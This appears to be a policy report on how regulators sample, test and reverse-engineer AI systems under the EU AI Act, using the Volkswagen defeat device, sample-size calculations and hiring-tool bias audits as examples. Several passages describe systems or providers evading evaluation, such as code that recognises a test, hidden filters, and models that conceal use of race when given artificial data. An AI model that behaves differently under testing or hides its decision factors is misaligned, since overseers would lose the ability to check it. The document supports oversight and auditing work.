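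Providers worry about experts with ties to their competitors. CCIA Europe complained that the draft gave providers no formal way to object to an expert and allowed the same person to evaluate several rival models. Under the final text, a provider may submit reasoned observations about an expert, and the Commission may end the appointment if the observations "manifestly and unequivocally" prove that the expert doesn't meet the criteria. An expert may still evaluate rival models, but the Commission must take previous appointments into account.

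CCIA Europe also opposed direct appointments from the scientific panel, because the panel can issue the alert that leads to an evaluation. A member who had warned that a model was dangerous might then test whether the warning was correct. The Commission kept the option, but it could reduce the problem by choosing panel members who had no part in the alert.

The AI Office is still preparing for this work. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing and made its first formal information requests on 24 August 2026. Evaluations may follow if the answers are insufficient.

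### What officials lose by working remotely

When a company demonstrates its system or opens an account for officials, it controls what they see. Ofcom, for example, sees the screen that an engineer chooses to share. Access to the hosting infrastructure could help evaluators check which version of a model they are testing, but the provider sets up that access too. Officials can largely avoid this control by using a publicly available service under an assumed identity.

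The company also has time to prepare. Ofcom's notice gives it at least a week, often after the two have discussed a draft, and the Commission's decision specifies what officials want to examine. Advance notice undermines an evaluation of a model's abilities less than an investigation of what the company knew, because a developer could hardly retrain a large model in a week to remove its ability to plan a break-in.

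Officials working remotely also can't search for things they don't know to request. Ofcom's notice has to describe the test, and the Commission's decision has to specify the components. Even an evaluator with employee-level access to the model probably can't read the chat channel where employees discuss its faults. An inspector in the office might notice a dashboard of failed safety tests on an engineer's screen and ask to see its history, but an official in Brussels who had never heard of the dashboard wouldn't know to ask for it.

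## How does a regulator take a sample of an AI system?

A market surveillance authority that buys a toaster can test it repeatedly, take it apart, and store an identical one in case the manufacturer disputes the result. An authority that buys access to an AI system on a company's servers gets only answers from the version running at the time. If the company disputes those answers six months later, it may already have replaced that version.

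The AI Act provides for remote sampling, which would make little sense if a sample had to be a physical object. For a hosted system, a sample probably means the access that officials obtain and the outputs they collect with it.

### From toasters to chatbots

For ordinary goods, the number of samples depends on the suspected fault. *Good Practice for Market Surveillance* says one example is enough to show a design fault, such as a missing safety device, because every unit has the same design. An authority needs a statistical sample only if it wants to describe a whole group of products. Some tests destroy the product, so the laboratory needs spares. Some countries' laws may also require a sealed spare for independent testing.

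An AI system can have faults that appear consistently or only occasionally. A few well-chosen CVs will expose a hiring tool with a fixed rule that rejects everyone over 50. But a chatbot might give dangerous medical advice only once in a thousand answers, so one harmless answer is almost no evidence that it is safe.

Under the guide, the authority must also prove that the samples it acquired break the rules, but a company that believes only those samples are faulty must prove that itself. On this approach, a provider that calls a discriminatory score a one-off would have to prove it, probably from its own logs. However, the guide isn't binding, and the provider could object that a language model's answers vary by chance far more than toasters of the same design do.

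Under *Test purchases, powers of entry etc and warrants*, a schedule to UK rules on electrical equipment, a seller facing proceedings after a test purchase can ask to have the same item tested. With a hosted AI system, the company rather than the authority still has the product. The company can repeat the query if it kept the right version, but the authority has only a record of the answer.

### Four ways of supplying an AI system

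What officials can keep depends mainly on how the company delivers the system to its customers.

| Form of supply | What officials can acquire | What they can preserve | What they can retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downloadable weights | The model itself | An exact copy | The same model, years later, without the developer's help |
| Software inside a device | The device and the software on it | A spare device, sealed and offline | Whatever works without the company's servers |
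| Hosted API | Answers | A record of each query and answer | The version the company currently offers |
| Business customers only | Access through a contract or a customer's account | Scores, settings and logs | The customer's set-up, while the account and the version last |

Sampling a model with downloadable weights is the closest equivalent to taking a toaster for testing. Officials can usually download the weights without any special power, compute a hash to identify the file, and run the model on their own computers. If the developer disputes a finding, its experts can repeat the test on an identical file. Officials also have to keep the software that runs the model and the settings they used, since both can change the answers. A large model needs expensive hardware. The result applies only to the model as published. A company that builds a chatbot on it adds its own instructions and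 filters, so officials would have to sample that chatbot separately.

Officials who buy a device may not have the whole product. If a talking toy sends a child's speech to a server and plays back the reply, the toy in the laboratory is little more than a microphone and a speaker. The laboratory should first test the toy offline to see which functions still work. It should also note the software version before connecting the toy to the internet, because the toy may install an update when it first connects. Buying several toys and leaving one in its box is a cheap way to keep a copy that no update has changed.

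With a hosted API, officials can send the same query again but can't be sure it will reach the same system. Some developers let customers choose a dated version of a model, which makes retesting easier until the developer retires that version. But the developer assigns the date, so officials need other evidence that the model behind it hasn't changed.

Systems sold only to businesses, such as the applicant-ranking tool, are the hardest to sample. Officials have three main options:

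- **Apply for a job.** An invented applicant learns only the outcome.
- **Pose as an employer.** This reveals the vendor's default settings but no real employer's filters, and officials may need a registered company, a sales meeting and a yearly contract.
- **Work through a real employer.** The authority can require an employer to provide information and then test the tool with that employer's own settings. The vendor needn't know, unless the employer tells it.

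The third option will probably give the best evidence for the least effort. Officials should have the employer create a dummy vacancy, because invented CVs submitted for a real job could push out real applicants.

### Test purchases and sweeps

Officials can sometimes use consumer law instead of product law. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/2394* (2017) sets out the minimum powers of national consumer authorities. According to a European Parliament summary, these include the power to buy goods or services as test purchases, under a cover identity where necessary. The inclusion of services helps because a chatbot subscription is plainly a service, whether or not it is also a product. But the regulation protects consumers, so it is of little use against a hiring tool that only employers buy.

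The European Commission coordinates consumer cases across the EU but can't enforce the rules itself (Xinhua, *EU proposes stronger online consumer protections, direct fining powers*, 2026). On 11 November 2026 it proposed a revision that would let it investigate large cases directly and impose fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. Non-EU companies would have to appoint a legal representative in the EU (EUbusiness, *New EU rules on consumer fairness to protect consumers online*, 2026). The European Parliament and the member states still have to agree.

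The Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act, a law on unfair practices towards consumers, at the same time. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) describes a ban on personalised prices that are likely to cause harm, where the trader knows with reasonable certainty that the customer is a minor or vulnerable. To check compliance, officials would need accounts that convincingly resemble different people, which takes more than a false name.

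Another EU law, the Cyber Resilience Act, covers the cybersecurity of software and connected devices. It requires authorities to carry out "sweeps", in which several of them check the same type of product at the same time. A sweep of talking toys, for example, might check whether strangers can listen in. Under Article 60, in the text reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman, sweeps may include products bought under a cover identity. The article applies from 11 December 2027. The Commission normally coordinates a sweep and may publish the combined results. If the product is also a high-risk AI system, the authorities responsible under the AI Act do the checking.

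Sweeps would also suit AI systems because officials in ten countries could send the same prompts on the same day, making an update less likely to explain any differences between their results. They could then check whether a chatbot's safeguards work as well in Latvian as in English. In its June 2026 paper *Towards the European Product Act*, the European consumer organisation BEUC asks for more joint sweeps of consumer products in general.

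### Paying without revealing who is paying

A cover identity doesn't work if the official's bank tells the seller who is paying. In June 2024 the Dutch finance minister complained to the Commission that Dutch authorities couldn't buy online without revealing who they were, because EU rules against money laundering require banks to send correct information about the payer with each transfer. The letter, the Dutch Ministry of Finance's *The power of authorities to use a cover identity* (2024), reports that the authorities had looked into gift cards, anonymous credit cards, employees' own bank accounts and outside buyers, and had found no permanent solution. Commission officials had suggested false passports or identity cards, which the ministry considered neither proportionate nor feasible. It wanted an exception in the payment rules.

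The Commission replied in August, in *Letter from Ministry of Finance, Netherlands re the power of authorities* (2024), that the rules do not prevent member states from making purchases under a cover identity. It added that any exception would need careful assessment, including against international standards, and pointed to a review of the payment rules due by 30 June 2027. The two positions are compatible, because an authority may be allowed to buy under a false name and still lack a bank card in that name.

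This matters more for AI than for toasters, because an AI seller can still give a regulator's account special treatment after the sale.

### Other obstacles to sampling AI

Some developers ask customers for proof of identity before giving them access to their most capable models. A false name will not pass this check unless the state also issues a matching identity document, a solution the Dutch ministry rejected.

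Terms of service often forbid users to collect answers automatically, reverse-engineer the system or try to get round its safeguards. A private contract presumably can't cancel a statutory power, but the company's software may still close the regulator's account automatically. Officials who send hundreds of requests for help with a poison look like the users a responsible developer tries to block. A developer that cuts them off may be doing its job well, so officials should record the block as a test result rather than an interruption.

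Personalisation also limits what a test account can show. Many chatbots adapt to a user's language, location, subscription and earlier conversations. An official's new account has no history, so the answers it gets may differ from those given to a lonely teenager after six months of daily use. Officials can build up accounts with different histories and compare them, but this takes time, and each result applies to only one type of user.

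Companies limit how many queries an account can send. Fifty a day is enough to check whether a hiring tool has an age filter, but it can make rare faults very slow to find. Officials can open more accounts, but then they have to maintain more identities and deal with more variation between accounts.

### The Temu purchases

The Commission's case against the online marketplace Temu shows what test purchases can add to an investigation. Under the Digital Services Act, very large platforms must assess the risk that illegal products reach consumers through them. Temu's assessment for 2024 relied on general information about online retail. The Commission had an independent testing organisation buy products as an ordinary customer would ("mystery shopping") and test them.

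A very high percentage of the selected chargers failed basic safety tests, according to the European Commission's *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026). A high percentage of the baby toys posed medium to high risks, because they contained chemicals above the legal limits or had parts that could come off and suffocate a child. A senior official quoted in Cyprus Mail's *EU fines Temu €200 million over unsafe products* (2026) said that some chargers had caught fire.

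The Commission fined Temu for its poor risk assessment, not for the chargers. It used the purchases to show that Temu had seriously underestimated how often customers would come across illegal goods. An AI regulator could use the same method, since developers of the most capable general-purpose models must also assess the risks their models pose. If a developer reports that its chatbot almost never gives useful help with a cyberattack, and officials get such help in one answer out of fifty, the officials have strong evidence against the report. They would not need to prove that any single answer was illegal.

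The Commission's announcement gives neither the number of products tested nor the exact failure rates. If the testers chose chargers that already looked suspicious, the failure rate would overstate the danger of Temu's chargers as a whole. However, data from customs and market surveillance authorities also showed high rates of non-compliance in the categories tested.

The fine came on 28 May 2026, 19 months after the Commission opened proceedings. A charger can sit in a laboratory for that long and still fail the same test, but a chatbot would probably have gone through several versions. Its developer could then say that the regulator had tested a product that no longer existed. That would not excuse the earlier breach, but it would make the authority's records much more important.

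### How many queries are enough?

Officials looking for a rare fault can calculate how many queries they need. Let *p* be the share of a system's answers that break a rule. The chance that one answer is clean is 1 − *p*, and the chance that *n* independent answers are all clean is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one breach, officials need the chance of seeing none to be 5%, which gives

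n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

where ln is the natural logarithm. Rounded up, the formula gives these figures:

| Share of answers that break the rule | Queries needed | Time at 50 queries a day |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 1 day |
| 1% | 299 | 6 days |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 60 days |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 600 days |

By the same formula, if officials send 299 queries and find no breaches, they can say with 95% confidence that the breach rate is below 1%. This doesn't show that the system is safe, because with a true rate of 0.1% they would still have a 74% chance of finding nothing. At that rate, a popular chatbot would produce 10,000 breaches in every ten million answers.

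Any such rate depends on the prompts. Officials who write the most provocative questions they can will find more breaches than ordinary users would. That is fine if the rule forbids the output altogether, but the rate would be a misleading estimate of how often users come to harm.

A person or a program also has to judge every answer. If 0.1% of answers are real breaches, a sample of 2,995 will contain about three. A program that wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers will add about 30 false alarms. People therefore need to read everything the program flags, and a random selection of what it passes.

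### Comparing two groups

For the applicant-ranking tool, officials usually want to compare two groups of applicants. The number they need depends on how large a difference they want to be able to detect. If the tool selects 30% of younger applicants and 24% of older ones, the ratio is 0.8, exactly the US four-fifths threshold. The usual approximation for the number in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.30 × 0.70 + 0.24 × 0.76] / (0.30 − 0.24)²

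The 1.96 comes from a two-sided test at the 5% level, so a tool with no real difference between the groups would fail by chance one time in twenty. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, the chance of detecting the difference if it exists. The result is about 860 applicants per group, or 1,720 in all. If the rates were 30% and 27%, officials would need about 3,550 per group, since halving the difference roughly quadruples the number.

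Even a sample of 860 per group would show only that the two rates differ. If the true ratio is exactly 0.8, random variation will put the measured ratio above 0.8 about half the time. To prove that a tool falls below a legal threshold, an authority needs a larger sample, unless the tool falls well below it.

Officials can test considerably fewer CVs if they use pairs of invented CVs that differ only in age, because matching removes the differences in education and experience that make separate groups so variable. They count the pairs in which the tool selects only one CV. If a tool selects 30% of younger applicants and 24% of older ones, it might select only the younger version in 7% of pairs and only the older version in 1%. About 172 pairs, or 344 CVs, would then be enough for the same significance level and power.

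A paired test, however, shows only whether the tool reacts to age when everything else is the same. It can miss a tool that penalises career breaks, which may be more common among older applicants, because both CVs in a pair would contain the same break. Only the records of real applicants would show the tool's full effect on older people.

### Related prompts and silent updates

These calculations assume that each query is an independent draw from the same system. Officials can easily break both parts of that assumption.

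Officials learn more from ten different questions than from ten rewordings of one, because a model that answers one version safely will probably answer the others safely too. Statisticians correct for this with the "design effect", 1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*, where *m* is the number of related queries in each cluster and *r* measures how similar their results are, from 0 to 1. With 30 questions, ten versions of each and *r* at 0.5, the design effect is 5.5. The 300 queries then provide as much evidence as about 55 independent ones, so a clean result rules out breach rates above roughly 5%, compared with 1% for 300 independent queries. Repeating one question is useful only for measuring how much the answers vary by chance.

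An update during the test can spoil it without anyone noticing. If the original breach rate is 0.1% and the company fixes the fault halfway through the 2,995 queries, the chance of seeing at least one breach falls from 95% to about 78%. An average over the whole test would not give the breach rate of either version.

Updates can mislead officials even more when they are comparing groups. If they submit the younger applicants' CVs on Monday and the older applicants' on Thursday, an update on Wednesday could look like age discrimination, or hide it. They can avoid this by submitting the younger and older versions of each CV close together and in random order. They can also repeat a small fixed set of prompts every day. A sudden change in the answers suggests that the system has changed, and officials can then analyse the results from before and after that date separately.

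Officials should also decide the number of queries before they start testing. If they keep testing until a difference becomes statistically significant, they will accuse fair systems far more often than the one time in twenty that a 5% significance threshold allows.

### What to record with each query

*Good Practice for Market Surveillance* recommends a sampling document with the details on the label, the number of samples, photographs, the place and date, and the signatures of the inspector and the company's representative. No company representative can sign during an undercover test of a chatbot, so the record has to be good enough without one. For each query, officials should keep:

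- the exact text sent, with any instructions, files and earlier messages in the conversation
- the complete answer as it arrived, including refusals, warnings and error messages
- the date and time to the second, with the time zone
- the name of the model or product, and any version number the service gave
- the settings, such as the one that controls how random the answers are, and whether the chatbot could search the web or remember earlier conversations
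- the account, its subscription, its apparent location and its history
- any request number that the service returned, which would help the company find the same exchange in its own logs

Officials should also save failed and blocked queries, because otherwise a company could accuse them of choosing only the bad answers. A screen recording helps when the service has no API. At the end of each day, officials can compute a hash of the records and send it to an independent timestamping service, to prove that nobody edited the records later.

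The authority should have an order to preserve evidence ready before it contacts the company. The order should name the dates and versions tested and cover the weights, instructions, filters and logs. If the company keeps these, both sides can rerun the disputed queries on the same system. For a hosted product, this is the closest equivalent to keeping a spare physical sample.

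## What can reverse-engineering establish?

Officials who have obtained a sample can try to reverse-engineer it, which means working out how it functions by testing it, observing it or taking it apart. This can show that a product breaks a rule, and sometimes how. In the clearest precedent, the case of Volkswagen's diesel cars, one group of researchers measured exhaust on the road and another later took the engine software apart.

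### The Volkswagen road tests

The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, wanted to show European lawmakers that diesel cars could run cleanly. It hired West Virginia University to test three diesel cars sold in the United States, where emissions limits were strict. The tests ran from March to May 2013, according to a timeline by Thiruvengadam (2019), one of the testers.

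The university's report, *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014), appeared a year later. The researchers checked the cars for fault codes, fitted each with a portable analyser and drove it on five routes through Californian cities, motorways and hills. One car emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides, and another 5 to 20 times. The third exceeded the limit only on hilly rural roads. The two worst cars were both below the limit in the official test, on rollers in a laboratory.

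The measurements ruled out some innocent explanations. The worst car's emissions rose by up to 90% while its soot filter cleaned itself, far too little to explain a 15-fold excess. The engines were already warm when the road tests began, so the excess can't be explained by the higher emissions usual in cold engines.

The report named no manufacturer and limited its conclusions to the three cars. WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) later identified the two worst as Volkswagens. More than two years after the tests, on 3 September 2015, the company's engineers admitted to California's regulator that they had used a "defeat device", meaning software or equipment that weakens emission controls in normal driving.

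The road tests proved that emissions were higher on the road than in the laboratory, but such a difference can be lawful. After the scandal, the British, German and French governments tested almost 150 diesel models in real driving, and about 90% exceeded the limit they had met in the laboratory, according to an article from the University of Michigan. The manufacturers replied that their devices fell under legal exemptions, such as the one for protecting the engine from damage.

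Whether an exemption applies depends on what the software does and when. US manufacturers must list and justify every such device when they apply for approval (ICCT, 2016). In the EU, the Court of Justice has since accepted only immediate risks of damage or accident to the engine as grounds for an exemption, according to ICCT's *Open letter to all European Market Surveillance Authorities* (2023).

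### The code that recognised a test

In *How They Did It* (2017), Contag, Li and colleagues explained how the Volkswagen device worked. They studied the software of the engine control unit, a computer that Bosch supplied to Volkswagen and other carmakers. They downloaded copies from Volkswagen's website for repair shops and got others from car enthusiasts who modify their engines. The enthusiasts also traded Bosch documents that named the software's variables, which made the code much easier to follow.

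An official emissions test prescribes the car's speed at every second, so anyone can calculate how far the car should have travelled at any moment. The main US test covers 17.77 km in 1,877 seconds. Volkswagen's software stored an upper and a lower limit on that distance for up to seven test profiles. Once the distance travelled had fallen outside the limits for every profile, the software treated the car as being on an ordinary road and could switch to settings that let it pollute more.

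The researchers then wrote a program, CurveDiff, to look for these pairs of limits in other versions of the software. It found a potential defeat device in 406 of 926 versions, spanning eight years. In at least 247 of them, the result of the check changed the settings for exhaust gas recirculation, a way to reduce nitrogen oxides.

This analysis proved that a mechanism existed in far more car models than the road tests had covered. But the researchers didn't measure exhaust, so they couldn't calculate from the code alone how much any car polluted. They also knew what to look for, because Volkswagen had already confessed.

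CurveDiff would miss a device that worked differently. The researchers examined the software of a Fiat 500X by hand and found a simple timer that made the car clean its nitrogen oxide trap less often after 26 minutes and 40 seconds, roughly the length of a standard test. Fiat Chrysler had denied that its diesel cars could detect a test.

### What EU vehicle law changed

The European Commission proposed new rules in 2016 in response to the scandal, according to Autovista24's *New EU regulation on vehicle type approval and checks comes into effect* (2020). These became the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2018/858 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2018), which has applied since September 2020.

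Each member state must now test at least one vehicle for every 40,000 newly registered in the previous year, with a minimum of five, so a country with two million registrations must carry out at least 50 tests. Where appropriate, authorities must use road tests as well as laboratory tests. The Commission runs its own tests, and if it hires a testing company, it can't choose the one that tested the model for approval. Manufacturers must give the Commission every setting it needs to repeat the approval test.

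Under Article 8(8), authorities must require companies to provide the information the authorities consider necessary, "including access to software and algorithms". They don't have to exhaust other methods first, as they must before getting access to source code under the AI Act.

Under Article 5, a vehicle also breaks the regulation if authorities can't reproduce the information its manufacturer supplied. The same rule would be useful for AI. If it applied to hiring tools, a provider would be in breach when officials repeated its bias test and got a different result, and officials wouldn't need to find the cause.

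Testers can also learn about hidden software without reading it. ICCT's *VW defeat devices* describes a seven-step method that uses only vehicle tests to identify suspicious changes in emission controls, and demonstrates it on two Mercedes-Benz cars. The simplest methods for AI work similarly.

### Changing one input at a time

Verma and colleagues point out that the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be explainable but prescribes no technique for checking this in an audit. Officials therefore have to choose a method, and the choice depends largely on how much access they have.

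Suppose applicants from a poor district complain that the applicant-ranking tool places them too low. The tool scores each applicant from 0 to 100, and the employer sees only those who score at least 70. Officials who can only submit CVs and see the results can run the paired test described earlier, this time changing only the postcode.

In an invented test of 500 pairs, both versions get the same result in 460. In 36 pairs only the version from a wealthy district passes, and in 4 only the version from the poor one. The postcode therefore changes the pass rate by 32 in 500, or 6.4 percentage points. McNemar's test, a standard method for paired results, uses only the pairs that differ:

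χ² = (|36 − 4| − 1)² / (36 + 4) = 24.0

Anything above 3.84 is statistically significant at the 5% level, so chance is a very unlikely explanation.

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) used this method on fourteen language models. They gave each model 24,024 pairs of applicant profiles that differed only in the name, which suggested a Black or a White applicant, and asked whether to invite each applicant to a phone interview. GPT-3.5-turbo, released in 2023, favoured White names by 2.12 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.82 to 2.43. The thirteen newer models either showed no significant gap or favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points.

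Fourteen separate tests at the 5% level would have about an even chance of producing at least one false alarm. Gao and colleagues therefore also applied a stricter threshold, under which two of the nine gaps in favour of Black names were no longer significant. Officials who test a hiring tool for many characteristics should also apply a stricter threshold.

A larger problem is that the result may hold only under the test conditions. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found little bias when they gave language models a simple hiring task and told them not to discriminate. When they added realistic details, such as a description of company culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10%, interview rates differed by up to 12% between groups. This is another reason to test the tool through a real employer.

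Regulators should ask for scores as well as decisions. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) found that numerical scores revealed changes in qualifications that yes-or-no answers hid. It found no overall effect of names, but possible effects for particular combinations of job and model.

Once officials know that postcode matters, they can investigate why by creating identical dummy vacancies in both districts. If applicants who live near the job do better in both cases, the tool is probably measuring the distance to work, and a sudden drop at 30 km would suggest that somebody wrote a cut-off. If applicants from the wealthy district do better wherever the job is, the tool is probably responding to the district itself. The test can't show whether the model learned that preference or an employee typed in a list of unwanted postcodes.

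Even if the tool does not use the postcode, it may infer the district from a school or a sports club, and a paired test can miss this. *Beyond the Name* (2026) reports that language models could recover applicants' social and cultural background from the free text of anonymised CVs at an overall rate of 0.757.

These tests take work to prepare, and officials have to repeat them whenever the provider retrains the model. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) proposes using language models to write the CVs, changing one characteristic at a time and keeping the qualifications fixed. This would save money, but officials would need to check that the CVs were equivalent.

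### Fitting a simpler model

Officials with many recorded scores can look for a simple formula that reproduces them. For the ranking tool, the formula might start at 60 points, add 3 for each year of experience and subtract 5 for living in the poor district. This formula describes how the tool behaves, even if the tool calculates scores in a completely different way.

In *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring*, Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues (2026) did this for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. They invented 10,800 freelance software developers, covering every combination of characteristics such as skills, experience, daily rate and name. They paired each developer with 16 project descriptions and had the model score each of the 172,800 pairs out of 10.

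A linear formula explained 90% of the variation in the scores. Applicants lost 2.25 points for too little experience, 1.2 points for having no reputation on the platform, and 0.7 points for very different skills. Names that suggested a woman or an Arab man barely changed the score on average.

The average hid two effects that largely cancelled out. An Arab man whose profile matched the project perfectly scored slightly lower than an otherwise identical European man, but the model penalised Arab men less for lacking experience. A formula reveals such patterns only if the analyst includes terms for combinations of factors. Personal characteristics had more influence when the researchers asked the model to rank applicants side by side instead of scoring them individually, so officials need to use the same procedure as the employer.

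Records of real applicants are harder to analyse than invented profiles. Hoffmann and colleagues varied every characteristic independently, but in real life most applicants from the poor district may have attended the same two schools. The formula could then attribute low scores to the postcode, the schools or both, and fit the scores about equally well in each case.

More complex stand-ins have the same weakness. *Rule of Thumb* (Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues, 2026) repeated an audit in which journalists had trained a model to imitate Amazon's product ranking and then examined the imitation. The repeat produced several imitations that were about equally accurate, at 0.69 to 0.72, but differed in which product features mattered most. Amazon could therefore have disputed the audit by choosing another imitation.

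### Explaining decisions from records alone

Rawal and colleagues propose a method that needs neither an imitation nor new queries. It uses recorded decisions to estimate how much each fact about an applicant helps to predict the outcome:

C(x) ≈ F(G + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …)

Here C(x) is the system's decision about applicant x, and G is the best guess when nothing is known about the applicant. Each f is the adjustment for one fact, such as the postcode, and F converts the total into a probability. During training, the method hides facts at random so that it learns to make the best guess from those that remain.

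For the ranking tool, the guess might start at a 30% chance of passing and fall to 18% once it accounts for the applicant living in the poor district. Officials could run this analysis on old logs even if the provider had deleted the model. They could also add facts the tool never received, such as ethnicity, if they had lawful access to them. In a test on a CV filter built with GPT-4.1-nano, the researchers added race, gender and political orientation and found that all three had negligible importance.

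The method can also expose some deliberate concealment. Rawal and colleagues tested it on models that secretly used race or gender but behaved differently when given artificial data. In each of ten experiments, it identified the secret factor as the most important in at least 89% of cases, and in six of them it did so in every case. Two popular methods that rely on altered inputs almost always failed.

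The main weakness of reverse-engineering is that it shows what predicts a decision, which may differ from what causes it. For example, applicants from a poor district might be rejected because they have less experience, but their postcode would still help to predict the result.

The opposite error is also possible. In one experiment, Rawal and colleagues removed the statistical link between age and diabetes from their data and trained a model on the result. Their method gave age almost no importance, while methods that alter inputs gave it some. They see this as a strength of their method because they wanted to learn about diabetes. A regulator who wants to know whether a different age would have changed an applicant's score needs a method that alters inputs.

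Rawal and colleagues recommend their method to regulators partly because they read Article 74(12) of the AI Act as giving authorities access to recorded outputs but no right to try new inputs. That reading seems too narrow, because Article 74(12) leaves intact the authorities' general powers over products, which include obtaining and testing samples. The method is most useful when the relevant version of a system no longer runs, or as a first step in deciding which inputs to test.

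### Reading the source code

Source code is the text that programmers write. To find out how the ranking tool uses postcodes, an examiner would search the code for the postcode field and follow it from the uploaded CV to the final list. The examiner also needs the settings the program loads and a record of which version was running, because archived code may never have reached customers.

The search could settle what the paired tests left open. It might find a line of code that drops everyone who lives more than 30 km away, or a table of unwanted postcodes. Such a rule is strong evidence because inspectors can see from it exactly who is affected, including people no test imitated. Volkswagen's distance limits were this kind of rule, but Contag and colleagues had to recover them from compiled software, which is much harder to read than source code.

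The examiner might instead find that the program passes the whole CV, including the postcode, to a neural network and receives a score. The examiner can then learn almost nothing from the code about how the postcode affects the score. A neural network multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and repeats this many times. Programmers write those steps, but training sets the weights, and the same code with different weights can produce a completely different ranking.

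For example, Gao and colleagues gave all fourteen models the same instructions and profiles, yet the gaps ranged from 2.12 points in favour of White names to 3.01 in favour of Black names. An inspector who read only the researchers' program would have found nothing to explain the difference.

*Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025) describes an older example, in which Amazon's CV-ranking model learned to mark down CVs containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club". The model could learn this without anyone writing a rule against women. Training code can still be useful, because it shows which data the developers used and what they trained the model to predict. If the ranking tool learned from an employer's past hiring decisions, for example, it may have copied the employer's preference for certain districts.

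### Examining weights and internal activity

To find out what the weights do, an examiner usually runs the model and records its internal activity as it processes a CV. Many models appear to represent a concept, such as gender, as a direction in this activity. The examiner can estimate the direction by comparing two groups of texts:

d = (r₁ − r₂) / σ

Here r₁ and r₂ are the average activity for each group, and σ measures how much the activity normally varies. The examiner then sets the model's activity along that direction to the midpoint between the two groups, which removes most of the difference, and runs the CVs again. If the decisions change, the model was probably using the concept.

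Karvonen and Marks did this with race and gender in three families of open models: Gemma-2, Gemma-3 and Mistral. Their change usually reduced the gap in interview rates to under 1%, and always to below 2.5%. They also removed names from CVs and added membership of an alumni network, either from a historically Black college or from a mainly White one of similar standing. The models treated the two groups differently, and removing the race direction, which the researchers had estimated from unrelated texts, greatly reduced the difference.

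Officials could test postcodes the same way. If removing the race direction also removed the poor district's disadvantage, the model had probably treated the postcode as a sign of race. Neither the paired test nor the code could show this, and the finding could turn a complaint about postcodes into a case of racial discrimination.

This evidence is less certain than a line of code. A direction that correlates with race may also carry information about income or region, and removing it can disturb the model in other ways. In the Gemma-3 models, scores on a general knowledge test fell by 1% to 3.7%. Officials should also try removing a few unrelated directions to check that the gap doesn't change.

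When Karvonen and Marks asked the models for written reasons before each decision, the reasons sounded neutral even where the results were clearly biased. Officials who ask a hiring tool why it rejected someone should therefore treat the answer as another output to test.

### Does it make sense to leave source code until last?

The European Commission's text of Article 74(13) lets authorities get source code only after other tests and checks "have been exhausted or proved insufficient". This order is sensible for behaviour that a model has learned, because tests reveal more about such behaviour than code does and put fewer trade secrets at risk.

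The order works less well for written rules, because the law delays access to code where code is most informative. Officials may be able to read a filter in an hour, but finding it from outside could take them weeks, especially if it affects only a rare combination of facts. Suppose the tool rejects applicants who live in one of five postcodes, are over 55 and apply at a weekend. Officials would have to try that exact combination without knowing that it mattered.

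The words "or proved insufficient" reduce the problem, because officials don't have to run every conceivable test. If they find a postcode effect and can't tell whether it comes from a rule or from the model, they can reasonably argue that testing has proved insufficient. The Volkswagen road tests would have justified a request for the code on the same grounds.

The condition is hardest to meet when a hidden rule works so well that the tests find nothing wrong. Officials could then argue only that they had exhausted the tests, and the provider could always suggest another test. Vehicle authorities don't have this problem, because Article 8(8) lets them decide what they need.

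AI authorities may be able to get much of what they need without asking for code, because thresholds, lists of postcodes and instructions to a language model are often stored as settings or plain text. An authority could demand these as technical information under the general product rules, although a provider might argue that they are part of the code. If the law treated them separately from code and let officials see them early, allowing access to the remaining code only as a last resort would do little harm.

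The condition also limits access to checking the requirements for high-risk systems, and the Act's bans on certain practices are in a different chapter. An authority that suspects a video-interview tool of secretly recognising emotions may therefore have to link its request to a high-risk requirement, such as accuracy or record-keeping.

### Which breaches can outputs prove?

How far officials need to go depends on the rule they are enforcing.

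| Suspected breach | What outputs can prove | What else officials need |
|---|---|---|
| An AI-generated image lacks the required machine-readable mark | The breach itself | A record showing that the system produced the image |
| A hiring tool puts an ethnic group at a disadvantage | The disadvantage | The employer's justification, if it offers one |
| A video-interview tool recognises emotions | At most, that facial expressions affect the score | Proof that the system infers emotions, such as a stored enthusiasm score |
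| The provider did not test properly for bias | Only that bias exists | The provider's test records |
| A company deliberately rejected applicants from a group | The pattern of rejections | A written rule, an instruction or staff messages |

Discrimination claims often don't require proof of a mechanism. Under EU law, a neutral criterion such as postcode can be unlawful if it puts an ethnic group at a particular disadvantage and the employer can't justify it, even if nobody intended harm. Once an applicant establishes facts that suggest discrimination, the employer must prove there was none. US law also allows claims over unequal effects, but a claim of deliberate discrimination requires proof of intent. In June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, which sells AI screening software, must face class-action claims that its algorithms discriminated against Black applicants,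 women and older workers, Gao and colleagues report.

Even when outputs are enough to prove a breach, the provider needs to know the mechanism to decide what to repair. Deleting the postcode, for example, would achieve little if the model can infer the district from a school. The mechanism also affects who is responsible. The employer is likely to be responsible for a filter it switched on, and the provider for a bias in the model.

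Code can be good evidence of intent. Storing the distance profiles of seven emissions tests has no obvious innocent purpose. Contag and colleagues found that some software from December 2014, when California's regulator was already investigating Volkswagen, also checked the angle of the steering wheel. A car on rollers doesn't need steering, so the extra check would make it easier to recognise a test.

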